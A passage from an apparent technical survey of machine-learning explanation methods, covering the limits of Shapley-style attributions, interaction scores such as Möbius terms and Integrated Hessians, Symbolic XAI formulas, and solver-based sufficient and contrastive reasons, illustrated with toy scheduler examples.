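A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. People do make such inferences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials, which concluded that criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measure of patient survival.

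### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not prove that scores mislead people about most trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a simple family of one-feature functions, axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the direction of the output between 25% and 50% of the time. This is better than chance but poor for such simple functions.

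They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some tabular datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a weighted sum to the model near one input) did much better. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. The image results are less relevant to practice because each feature was a single pixel, and people usually ask about whole regions.

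The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. They always show correctly whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. In the example, the gradient for the user is 1 under A and −1 under B. But the gradient can be misleading when the change is large enough to cross a bend in the function.

The theorem also doesn't apply to running the model repeatedly, because the question is about the outputs at nearby inputs, and those runs produce them directly. For the two schedulers, trying queue lengths of 0.4 and 0.6 is enough to find the difference. An unknown model may need more runs, because its output could change in a narrow range between the inputs tested. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore limit how steep the model can be, which also limits how narrow such a range can be. If one randomly chosen input has probability p of detecting the change,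 n independent tries miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

Testing can require many runs. In the example with ten features, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect an effect at least 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features if the question covers all their combinations. Still, 20,000 runs are feasible for many models, and a narrow question often needs far fewer.

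### A theorem about ranking correlated features

Scores can also change when an engineer retrains a model, because training may put the weight on either of two correlated features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study what this does to rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values. They consider three properties:

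- *Faithful*: the ranking places one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher score.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking decides every pair, without ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that add up.

Their theorem assumes that, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first scores higher and another in which the second does. They call this the Rashomon property. If it holds, no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

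The proof is by contradiction. Let model f score feature j above feature k, and let model f′ score k above j. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must put one feature above the other, say j above k. Because it is stable, it must keep this order for f′. But to be faithful to f′, it must put k above j. If the ranking puts k above j instead, the same argument works with f.

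Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer. They describe the proof as deliberately simple, and most of the substance is in the assumption. To justify the assumption, they consider two features that can be swapped without changing the statistics of the data. If a model relies more on the first, swapping its two inputs gives an equally accurate model that relies more on the second. A training procedure that treats the features alike is equally likely to produce either model, so either feature is equally likely to rank higher.

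For example, the amount of data waiting for a user and the time it has been waiting may rise and fall together. A scheduler that uses only the amount could then make nearly the same decisions as one that uses only the time. Their scores would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each would be correct for its scheduler.

Gradient boosting builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. When two features are correlated, the one chosen first absorbs most of the signal they share. Caraker and colleagues derive a formula for how many times more often the trees use that feature than the other. It predicts a ratio of 5.26 for a correlation of 0.9, but the ratio in their experiments was only 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth. The impossibility theorem doesn't depend on this formula.

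### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues found unstable scores in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also tested how far apart two features' true effects must be for retraining not to change their order. When the features had a correlation of 0.7 and effects of around 1, a difference of 0.2 was enough. At a correlation of 0.9, with the same difference, the order changed 48% of the time in one experiment but never in another. The problem clearly gets worse as the correlation rises, but the difference needed to prevent it is uncertain.

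Their remedy is to train several models and average the scores. In one experiment with artificial data, averaging over 25 models cut the rate at which pairs changed order from 16–19% to 3–4%. For two measurements in a breast-cancer dataset, however, the order still changed about 30% of the time with 25 models, and it took 50 to bring this to zero. If two features are interchangeable, averaging over enough models produces a tie, so completeness is lost.

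Whether this is an improvement depends on the question. If a regulator wants to know which features models trained on certain data tend to rely on, a tie is more accurate than a ranking that depends on a random seed. But the average is the wrong measure for an engineer who wants to know why one deployed scheduler made a mistake, because that scheduler may use only one of the two features, and its own scores would show that.

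### Three separate failures

These theorems are easy to confuse with the loss of logical relations. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that scores with both completeness and linearity can fail to predict the effect of changing a feature. Caraker and colleagues describe this result as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

Neither theorem requires features to interact. The schedulers A and B use only one feature, so there is no relation between features for the scores to lose. Bilodeau and colleagues' general construction also only adds up functions of single features. The scores instead lose the shape of a function between the baseline and the input, and beyond them. In the retraining example, each scheduler copies one feature. Its scores describe it correctly, and a problem arises only when someone wants a single ranking for both schedulers.

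By contrast, scores can lose logical relations within one fixed model whose features are independent. AND and OR can give a user the same scores without any retraining, even if the scores correctly indicate whether a longer queue could ever help.

The remedies differ too. Averaging over many trained copies of the AND scorer makes the scores more stable, but the average still cannot distinguish AND from OR. Running one model on more inputs can show its logic and the effect of changing a feature, but not whether another training run would produce a model that relies on the same features. Scores for pairs of features can distinguish AND from OR, but they are zero for both A and B, so an engineer cannot use them to predict which way the output will move when the queue grows.

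## Interaction scores: measuring what features do together

An interaction score measures how much of a model's output comes from features acting together. For two binary features, the basic score is the pairwise difference:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

For the scheduler, this is the effect of a long queue when the channel is good, f(1,1) − f(0,1), minus its effect when the channel is poor, f(1,0) − f(0,0). If a scorer only adds the two features, the two effects are equal, so the difference is 0.

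| Scorer | Effect of a long queue, good channel | Effect of a long queue, poor channel | Pairwise difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| SUM | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| XOR | −1 | 1 | −2 |

A positive difference means that each condition makes the other more effective, and a negative one means that each makes the other less effective.

The four scorers all have different values, but other rules can share a value. For example, a scorer that gives the block only to users with a long queue and a *poor* channel gets −1, the same as OR. To tell these two apart, an engineer also needs the effect of each feature by itself.

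### One term for every set of features

The same idea extends to any number of features. Let v(S) be the output when the features in a set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. The term for S is whatever remains of v(S) after subtracting the terms for all the smaller sets inside S. As a single formula, where |S| is the number of features in S, it is

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} · v(T).

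Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform. The terms are also called Harsanyi interactions, after the economist John Harsanyi, who used them to study cooperative games. For the four scorers, the terms are the coefficients of the polynomials given earlier:

| Set | AND | OR | SUM | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| q and c | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

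The output for any user is the sum of the terms for every set whose features are all present (*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, 2025). Under OR, for instance, a user who meets both conditions gets 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The terms therefore determine the whole truth table. They also distinguish OR from the scorer that requires a long queue and a poor channel, whose terms are 1 for q, 0 for c and −1 for the pair.

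With three features, a term can involve all three. Suppose a scorer gives a block to every emergency caller (e = 1) and otherwise follows AND. Its output is e + qc − eqc, so the terms are 1 for e, 1 for the pair q and c, and −1 for all three. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) gives a rule that explains the −1. The term for a larger set is the smaller set's term with the extra feature present, minus its term with that feature absent. For an emergency caller, the queue and channel no longer matter, so their pair term is 0. For anyone else it is 1, so the term for all three is 0 − 1 = −1.

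Each term works like an AND, because it counts only when all its features are present. An OR of ten features therefore needs 1,023 terms. This is one reason some researchers add OR terms to the list or turn the list into logical formulas.

### Second derivatives

The pairwise difference compares four inputs that may be far apart. As they move closer together, the difference divided by the product of the two step sizes approaches the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂q∂c, which measures how quickly the gradient for q changes as c changes.

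For the product qc, this derivative is 1 everywhere. The AND scorer matches qc for the four users but not at values between theirs. Its gradient is (0, 0) where q + c is below 1 and (1, 1) where it is above 1, so the second derivative is 0 everywhere except on the bend at q + c = 1, where it does not exist.

The same is true of any network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. Computing second derivatives for the user at (1, 1) would reveal no interaction in any of the four scorers.

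### Integrated Hessians

A Hessian is a table of all the second derivatives of a function. Janizek and colleagues developed a method called *Integrated Hessians*, which looks for interactions along the line from the baseline to the input. They noticed that an Integrated Gradients attribution is itself a function of the input, so it is possible to apply Integrated Gradients to it a second time. This measures how much feature j contributed to the attribution of feature i. For two different features, the result is

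Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ st · ∂²f(x′ + st(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ds dt,

where s and t are the fractions of the line covered in the two applications. Each pair has two equal scores, Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ. Subtracting a feature's pair scores from its attribution leaves its *main effect*, and all the main effects and pair scores together add up to f(x) − f(x′).

To get second derivatives from a ReLU network, Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth approximation, when they compute the explanation. The network needs no retraining, but the scores describe a slightly different function. With β = 10, for instance, the AND score of a user who meets one condition rises from 0 to 0.07. A smoother function makes the integral easier to approximate, and Janizek and colleagues found that fewer than 300 points were generally enough.

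For the user at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the scores approach these values as SoftPlus approaches ReLU:

| Scorer | Main effect of each feature | Pair score (Γ_qc + Γ_cq) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| OR | 0.67 | −0.35 |
| SUM | 0.50 | 0 |
| XOR | 0.35 | −0.69 |

The pair scores are in the same proportions as the pairwise differences, so they distinguish all four scorers. The main effects are easier to misread. Under AND, a long queue has a main effect of 0.33, although a long queue alone never results in a block. The two features rise together along the line, so each main effect includes part of their joint effect.

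Janizek and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with five independent features. In one dataset, the target was a sum of products, one for each of the ten pairs of features (10x₁x₂ − 9x₁x₃ + 8x₁x₄ and so on). In the other, maxima and minima replaced the products. They trained a network on each dataset until it explained more than 99% of the variation, then used rank correlation to measure how well each method ranked the pairs for individual inputs. A correlation of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than chance.

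| Method | Products | Maxima and minima |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.991 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Second derivatives at the input | 0.008 | −0.086 |

These networks used a smooth function instead of ReLU, so their second derivatives were not zero. The second derivatives probably did badly because for 10x₁x₂ it is 10 for every input, while the product's contribution depends on the values of x₁ and x₂. When the researchers averaged the sizes of the scores over the whole dataset, all three methods ranked the pairs perfectly.

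The second column is more relevant to schedulers, since the minimum of two binary features is AND and the maximum is OR. The correlation of about 0.3 is weak, perhaps partly because some of a maximum depends on one feature alone and not on the interaction.

The method was more informative on a real problem. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how patients' leukaemia cells responded to pairs of drugs. Attributions showed that Venetoclax usually improved the predicted response, but by varying amounts. Integrated Hessians linked some of this variation to a strong negative interaction with a second drug, Artemisinin, and separate experimental data confirmed that the two drugs work less well together.

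The sign of an interaction score depends on whether the features raise or lower the output, as well as on how they combine. In a model that judges film reviews, the words "bad", "terrible" and "awful" in the same sentence interact positively. The model already rates "a bad movie" as almost certainly negative, so each further negative word changes the output little. Redundant features like these, as in an OR, have a negative interaction when they raise the output, but these words lower it, so the sign is reversed.

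### The Shapley interaction index

When a model has more than two features, the pairwise difference for two of them can depend on the others. The Shapley interaction index averages it over every possible background, meaning every set T of other features that might be present. For a set S of s features in a model with d features, the index is

Σ_T [(d − |T| − s)! · |T|! / (d − s + 1)!] · δ_S(T).

For a pair, δ_S(T) is the pairwise difference with the features in T switched on and the rest at their baseline. The weights sum to 1 and give each *size* of background the same total weight. In the emergency scorer, the pairwise difference for queue and channel is 1 without an emergency call and 0 with one, so the index is 1/2.

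An exact calculation requires the model's output for every set of features, which is more than a billion runs for 30 features. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, showed how to estimate the index, and others like it, from a sample. They rewrote the formula so that each output is multiplied by a weight that depends only on the size of the set and how much it overlaps with S. A single run of the model can then update the scores of every pair and larger group at once. The method has four steps:

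1. Run the model on all of the smallest and largest sets, as far as the budget allows. There are few of them, and they tend to have large weights.
2. Spend the remaining runs on randomly chosen sets of intermediate size.
3. For each score, multiply every sampled output by its weight, divide by the probability of choosing that set, and average the results.
4. Add the exact contribution from the first step.

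Dividing by the probability makes the estimate correct on average. With K samples, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where σ² is the variance of the sampled quantities.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared the estimates with exact values for film reviews of 14 words and photographs divided into 14 regions. SHAP-IQ was more accurate than the earlier method, which sampled random orders of the features. In one review, it gave high positive scores to the pairs "is, not" and "not, bad". For a rival index fitted by regression, the existing estimation method did better on reviews, but SHAP-IQ did better on artificial functions with 30 features. The researchers concluded that no method is best in every case.

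### Searching for the few interactions that matter

A model with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Methods for inputs of this size assume that only a few groups have a substantial effect, and search for those.

Measurements support this assumption for language models. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) ranked interactions by strength in models including Llama 3 and Qwen3 and found that a small number dominated. It gives conditions under which this should happen, such as the absence of interactions among very large groups. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that most interactions were close to zero, but notes that computing them exactly still takes a lot of computation.

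*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for interactions with a Fourier transform, which rewrites the output as a sum of XOR-like patterns. Each pattern depends only on whether the number of masked features in a group is odd or even. The XOR scorer needs one pattern besides a constant, while AND needs three. An earlier search that used Möbius terms failed in practice because it amplified noise. A Möbius term for five features adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so small errors can build up, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages over all outputs. The large coefficients that SPEX finds are easy to convert into Möbius terms or Shapley interactions.

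To find these coefficients, SPEX chooses masks that add them together in batches. If few coefficients are large, many batches contain only one large coefficient. Shifting the masks flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that depends on which features belong to its group. SPEX identifies the group from this pattern with an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy channels.

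SPEX works with about 1,000 features. Kang and colleagues measured faithfulness as R², the share of the variation in the model's output on randomly masked inputs that an explanation reproduces. On this measure, SPEX improved on single-feature scores by up to about 20%. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-feature methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX identified the double negative. For a question about a text of 128 sentences, the strongest group of three sentences SPEX found was exactly the three that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

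SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces that number about tenfold. It trains boosted decision trees to imitate the model on masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to reproduce the trees' predictions almost fully, and the explanations were roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a weighted sum of single features.

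The trees learn efficiently because when a group of features is important, its smaller subgroups usually are too. In two tasks, when Butler and colleagues removed one feature from an important group, the remaining group was also important more than 80% of the time. In their simulations, the method did worse without this hierarchy. XOR lacks the hierarchy, since its Fourier coefficient for the pair is large but those for the single features are zero. A decision tree that splits on one feature at a time gets no benefit from its first split on an XOR, so ProxySPEX could miss the relation that is least visible in single-feature scores.

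ProxySHAP, from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), also uses trees, but can correct the result by sampling the differences between the trees and the model. It handles thousands of features. Across 54 datasets, its errors were lower than those of ProxySPEX and the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude.

The correction can be noisy. For groups of up to k features out of n, it needs far more than n^(k−1) runs, so groups of up to three among 100 features need far more than 10,000. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for models with fewer than 30 features. Without the correction, the scores describe the trees, which may not have learned everything the model does.

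Even a short list of interactions can be hard to read. The SPEX and ProxySPEX papers both acknowledge that people find interactions harder to interpret than single-feature scores. Also, 200 coefficients is a lot to check for one prediction.

### Building the pairs into the model

Another option is to build a model from single-feature and pairwise functions, so that nobody has to estimate its interactions afterwards. Je-Gal and Lee (2026), in *Factorized Scheduling Principle*, do this for schedulers that repeatedly choose one user or item from several candidates. Each candidate gets a priority score,

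S(x) = Σₖ φₖ(xₖ) + Σ ψₖₗ(xₖ, xₗ),

and the highest score wins. Each φₖ is a curve for one feature, and each ψₖₗ is a surface for a pair.

Without further rules, it would be possible to move part of a curve into a surface and leave the total unchanged. Je-Gal and Lee therefore require each curve to average zero, and each surface to average zero along every row and column. They prove that this makes the division unique. For the product qc, with both features ranging from 0 to 1, the result is

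qc = 1/4 + (q − 1/2)/2 + (c − 1/2)/2 + (q − 1/2)(c − 1/2).

We can drop the constant because it doesn't affect the ranking. The queue's own curve now slopes, although its Möbius term is 0. The Möbius term describes the effect of a long queue when the channel is poor, while the curve describes that effect averaged over all channels. The surface still has a pairwise difference of 1.

The model learns from two signals. One raises the scores of choices that earned high rewards, and the other makes the scores consistent with rewards over time. In a test with eight candidates and a known priority rule, the learned scores ordered about 99.4% of candidate pairs correctly. This also held for 4, 16 and 32 candidates without retraining. The test favoured the model because the true rule was also a sum of curves and one surface.

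A simulated wireless task was harder. The features were channel quality, time since the user was last served, queue length and a meaningless random number. The amount of data sent was the smaller of what the channel could carry and what was in the queue, which is a graded version of AND. Je-Gal and Lee trained their scheduler once, with 10 users, and tested it with different numbers and populations of users. The table compares its average reward with that of the Whittle index (a classical priority rule), an additive network (which sums single-feature functions) and a deep Q-network (an ordinary reinforcement-learning model). They also estimated the Whittle index once, but trained the additive network and the deep Q-network separately for each number of users.

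| Users | Factorized scheduler | Whittle index | Additive network | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.131 | −0.073 |
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.115 | 0.109 | −1.313 |
| 15 | −0.285 | −0.337 | −0.251 | −1.965 |
| 20 | −0.781 | −0.888 | −0.752 | −2.609 |

The factorized scheduler sacrificed little performance for readability, and it transferred well. But the additive network, which has no interactions, received higher rewards at every size. The networks were trained separately, which may explain the difference, but the comparison gives no evidence that the pairwise surfaces improved performance on this task. When the task was clearing warehouse stock, the factorized scheduler did best at every size, with rewards between 0.63 and 0.74, while the additive network's rewards were between −9 and −30. Results on restocking an inventory were mixed.

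The learned functions are easy to inspect. In the wireless task, priority rises steadily with channel quality and barely changes with the random number. Among users with a good channel, the surface for channel and queue raises the priority of those with plenty of data to send and lowers the priority of those with almost none. The reduction offsets the increase these users get from the channel curve, so an engineer who looked only at the curve would overestimate how much a good channel helps them.

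This design has limits too. The number of possible surfaces grows with the square of the number of features, and the model cannot represent a relation that needs three features at once, such as the term −eqc in the emergency scorer's score.

### What can change an interaction score

Interaction scores depend on the baseline, as attributions do. If the baseline for the user at (1, 1) is the average of the four users, (0.5, 0.5), the pairwise difference is 0 for every scorer, because each scorer is linear between this baseline and the user. For AND, the difference is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.

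The choice of baseline can also reverse the sign of the pairwise difference. Suppose the rule is an AND, and an engineer compares a user with a short queue and a good channel to a baseline user with a long queue and a poor channel. If only the channel improves, the user gets the block, but if the queue also gets shorter, the user does not. The pairwise difference is therefore −1, and an engineer who inferred an OR from it would be wrong.

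Interactions also depend on which output is measured. SUM's score has no interaction, but with a cut-off of 0.5 its decisions match AND's, which have a pairwise difference of 1. For allocation, interactions are therefore worth computing for the final decision as well as the score behind it.

Different indices can also disagree about the same model, baseline and output. The Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions, but Fumagalli and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed on a unique extension to groups. These are three answers for an emergency caller with a long queue and a good channel:

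| Score | Queue and channel | Emergency and queue | Emergency and channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius term | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The disagreement comes from the three-way term of −1. The Möbius decomposition lists it separately. The Shapley interaction index adds half of it to each pair, and the Shapley–Taylor index, whose scores must add up to the output, adds a third. *TT-FSI* (2026) similarly describes the Faithful Shapley Interaction index as the Möbius terms plus a correction that redistributes the terms of larger groups.

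Some pair scores are also zero for a three-way XOR because they absorb larger terms. The pairwise difference for any two features is −2 when the third is off and +2 when it is on, and the Shapley interaction index averages these to 0. Janizek and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their film-review model, where some word pairs had scores that made little sense and may have reflected larger groups. The Möbius terms for the three-way XOR are 1 for each feature, −2 for each pair and 4 for all three. An engineer can reconstruct the rule from these terms, but only if they compute the three-way term.

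## Logical formulas in place of scores

A person with a full list of Möbius terms still has to work out the rule from the numbers. Some methods instead produce a logical formula, either by using the terms to score formulas or by proving that a formula guarantees the model's decision.

### Scoring a formula

*Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) divides the output into terms, such as the Möbius terms, with one for every set of features. It scores a formula by adding up the terms for the sets where the formula is true, treating the features in each set as present and all others as absent.

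For example, "q AND NOT c" is true only for the set that contains q alone, so its score is the term for q. These are the scores for the user with a long queue and a good channel, with the baseline at (0, 0):

| Formula | AND | OR | SUM | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q AND c | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| q AND NOT c | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| NOT q AND c | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| q | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

The last row equals the result of ablating q. Dividing each term in that row by the number of features in its set would give Shapley values, so ordinary attributions are a special case of this method.

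Schnake and colleagues build their formulas from AND and NOT because these two can express every logical relation. For instance, "q OR c" is the same as "NOT (NOT q AND NOT c)". Earlier methods that scored only AND and OR could not express a relation such as XOR, which requires a feature to be absent.

Their main example is the sentence "That was not bad", which a language model correctly classifies as positive. LRP gives high scores to "not" and "bad", so a reader can't tell whether each word is positive by itself. Symbolic XAI gives a high score to "not AND bad" but low scores to "not AND NOT bad" and "bad AND NOT not". This is the pattern in the AND column, where neither feature contributes anything without the other.

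### Searching for a formula

Researchers who have no formula in mind can search for one. Schnake and colleagues write each formula as a list of ones and zeros that shows which sets of features make it true, then choose the formula whose list correlates best with the terms. To limit the computation, they use only sets of up to four features. For text, they also require each part of a formula to be a run of consecutive words and allow AND at most twice.

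The winning formula is easy to misread as the model's rule. For the OR scorer, the terms are 0 for no features, 1 for q, 1 for c and −1 for the pair. "Exactly one of q and c" correlates with these terms at 0.90, and "at least one" at 0.17. A search over all formulas would therefore return XOR for the OR scorer, because the pair's term is negative. The formula correctly shows which terms are positive, but an engineer who wants the rule has to add up the terms for each user.

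### How well Symbolic XAI works

Schnake and colleagues tested their scores by removing words from film reviews one at a time and recording the model's output. A good method should find one order of removal that lowers the output quickly and another that keeps it high for as long as possible. The table shows the area under the output curve for 170 texts from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and 97 longer reviews. PredDiff scores each word by the effect of removing it.

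| Method | Treebank, lowering | Treebank, keeping high | Reviews, lowering | Reviews, keeping high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic XAI | −0.39 | 6.71 | −5.42 | 6.16 |
| LRP | 0.14 | 6.49 | −4.78 | 5.47 |
| PredDiff | 0.42 | 6.62 | −4.52 | 5.40 |
| Random order | 3.91 | 3.65 | 0.27 | 0.23 |

Symbolic XAI did best in every column, though it beat the other two methods by much less than they beat a random order. Symbolic XAI also had an advantage in the comparison, because it chose each word based on the words already removed, while the other methods ranked all the words at the start.

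The formula that best matches human judgement depends on what annotators were asked to do. In the Treebank, they rated each phrase without seeing the rest of the sentence, and their ratings agreed best with scores for the formula "this phrase and nothing else". In the longer reviews, they marked passages after reading the whole text, and their choices agreed better with scores that included the context.

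The search produced a more specific finding about sentences of the form "A but B", such as "Strange it is, but delightfully so." Schnake and colleagues ran it on 36 sentences in which B has the sentiment of the correct label and A has the opposite sentiment. In 83.9% of cases the best formula required words from B to be present, and in 93.5% it required words from A to be absent. They concluded that the model ignores A. As a check, they gave the model only B for 410 sentences, and its accuracy fell only from 84.63% to 84.39%.

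This check is weaker than it looks because B has the correct sentiment in all of these sentences. Any competent model should do well on B alone, whether or not it ignores A in the full sentence. A better test would be to replace A with a different phrase and see whether the output changes.

The method also works outside language. In a model that recognises facial expressions, the mouth without the eyes mattered most for a happy face, and the eyes without the mouth mattered most for a sad one. The combination of the two mattered little for either face. In a model of a molecule's energy, scores for single atoms showed no clear trend, but scores for pairs identified the oxygen and hydrogen atoms involved in the reaction.

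### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Formal explanation replaces scores with proofs. A *sufficient reason* is a set of features whose current values fix the decision, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive reason* is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the decision while all the others stay the same. Either kind is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) calls these abductive and contrastive explanations, and describes them as answers to "why?" and "why not something else?"

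The user who meets both conditions has these minimal reasons:

| Scorer | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Block | Queue and channel together | Queue; channel |
| OR | Block | Queue; channel | Queue and channel together |
| XOR | No block | Queue and channel together | Queue; channel |

Sufficient reasons distinguish AND from OR, unlike the attributions for this user. AND has one sufficient reason, which contains both features, while OR has two, each with a single feature. The operator can use contrastive reasons to see whether the queue was pivotal, since a pivotal feature is a contrastive reason by itself. SUM has the same reasons as AND or OR, depending on its cut-off.

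A contrastive reason must contain at least one feature from every sufficient reason, because otherwise some sufficient reason would stay fixed and the decision could not change. The minimal contrastive reasons are exactly the minimal sets that meet this requirement, and the same holds with the two kinds of reason swapped. Software can therefore use a list of one kind to find the other.

However, the reasons for one user don't determine the whole rule. A scheduler that gives blocks to users who meet both conditions *or neither* has the same reasons as AND for the user at (1, 1). An engineer would have to examine the idle user to find the difference.

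An example from Izza and colleagues shows how a sufficient reason can differ from a ranking by weight. A student's final mark is either the mark on an optional project or a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%), whichever is higher. A final mark of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. One student gets a B with 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 8 on the project. The minimal sufficient reason is the quiz and the project. The project guarantees a final mark of at least 8, and with a 5 on the quiz, even perfect marks on the exam and homework would raise the average to only 8.5. The exam has the largest weight in the average, but this student would get a B whatever the exam mark.

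This reason still covers only students with exactly 5 on the quiz and 8 on the project. Izza and colleagues "inflate" it by widening each value into a range for as long as the decision stays the same. In a version of this example, they find that any student with a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8 gets a B. This rule covers many more students and still has only two conditions.

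### How a solver proves sufficiency

To prove that a set of features is sufficient, software looks for a counterexample. It writes the network as a list of equations and inequalities, fixes the chosen features at their current values, lets the others take any allowed value, and requires the decision to be different. A program called a solver then either finds an input that meets all these conditions or proves that none exists. If none exists, the chosen features are sufficient.

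Suppose a user gets a block whenever the score is above 0, and the solver checks whether a long queue alone is sufficient. Under OR, the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − q − c). With q fixed at 1, this becomes 1 − ReLU(−c). Since c can't be negative, the ReLU term is 0 and the score is always 1, so there is no counterexample and a long queue is sufficient. Under AND, the score with q fixed at 1 is ReLU(c), which is 0 when c is 0, so the solver finds a counterexample and a long queue is not sufficient.

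To find a minimal reason, software can start with all the features and try dropping each one in turn. It leaves a feature out if the remaining features are still sufficient and otherwise puts it back. This takes at least one check per feature. When there are several minimal reasons, the order of the checks determines which one the software finds.

The checks can be very slow because each ReLU unit has two cases, on and off. A network with 50 units has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases, more than a quadrillion. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but they have no shortcut that works for every network.

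### Using activations to narrow the search

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, speed up the search with raw data from the network. They run it on the input they want to explain and note which units are on. They can then use this pattern in two ways:

- *Guiding* tells the solver to try each unit's observed state first. The solver can still consider the other state, so the proof covers the whole network.
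- *Fixing* removes the other state from the problem. The final formula must then include the condition that these units keep their states, and Kolárik and colleagues prove that the result is still correct for the original network.

Fixing can recover the logic of the small scorers from a single user. For the user at (1, 1), the OR scorer's unit is off, because 1 − q − c is −1. The unit stays off whenever q + c ≥ 1, and the score is then always 1. The AND scorer's unit is on, because q + c − 1 is 1. It stays on whenever q + c > 1, and the score is then above 0. The two explanations are

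- OR: if q + c ≥ 1, the user gets a block.
- AND: if q + c > 1, the user gets a block.

For users whose features are 0 or 1, the first condition means "at least one" and the second means "both". The activations alone could not have shown this, because they only determined which case to examine. The inequality came from the network's weights. The OR formula also leaves out some users who get a block, such as one with a half-full queue and a poor channel, for whom q + c is only 0.5. When an explanation of this kind applies, the network always makes the decision, but it may make the same decision in other cases.

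In larger networks, fixing every unit can be too restrictive. Kolárik and colleagues therefore also tested a hybrid that follows the gradient from the input to a nearby input that the network classifies differently. Units that switch on or off between the two inputs are probably important to the decision, so the solver can consider both of their states, but it fixes the other units.

After the solver proves that no counterexample exists, Craig interpolation extracts a more general formula from the proof. This formula can relate features to each other, as q + c ≥ 1 does. A list of fixed values or separate ranges can't express such a relation.

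Kolárik and colleagues trained networks with 50 units per hidden layer. The networks had 1 to 14 hidden layers for images of digits, traffic signs and everyday objects, and 1 to 8 for two medical datasets. They explained 100 inputs from each dataset and limited each explanation to 5 minutes for medical data, 10 for digits and objects, and 15 for traffic signs.

Without help from activations, the solver never finished on heart-attack networks with more than four layers. Guiding alone helped substantially. Fixing every unit was fastest on the medical data and traffic signs, but sometimes ran out of time on deeper networks for digits and objects. The hybrid usually came first or second. VeriX, an earlier tool that checks features one by one, was slightly faster on the heart-attack data but much slower on the images, which have up to 3,072 features.

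Fixing units produced broader explanations on the heart-attack networks that the researchers checked. Every explanation found by guiding alone fitted inside the one found by fixing all units. The researchers suggest that fixing units simplifies the problem, which makes it easier to generalise from the proof. This is strong evidence that activations can help produce logical formulas, although the networks were small. With 200 units per layer, several methods ran out of time.

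### Scores and proofs compared

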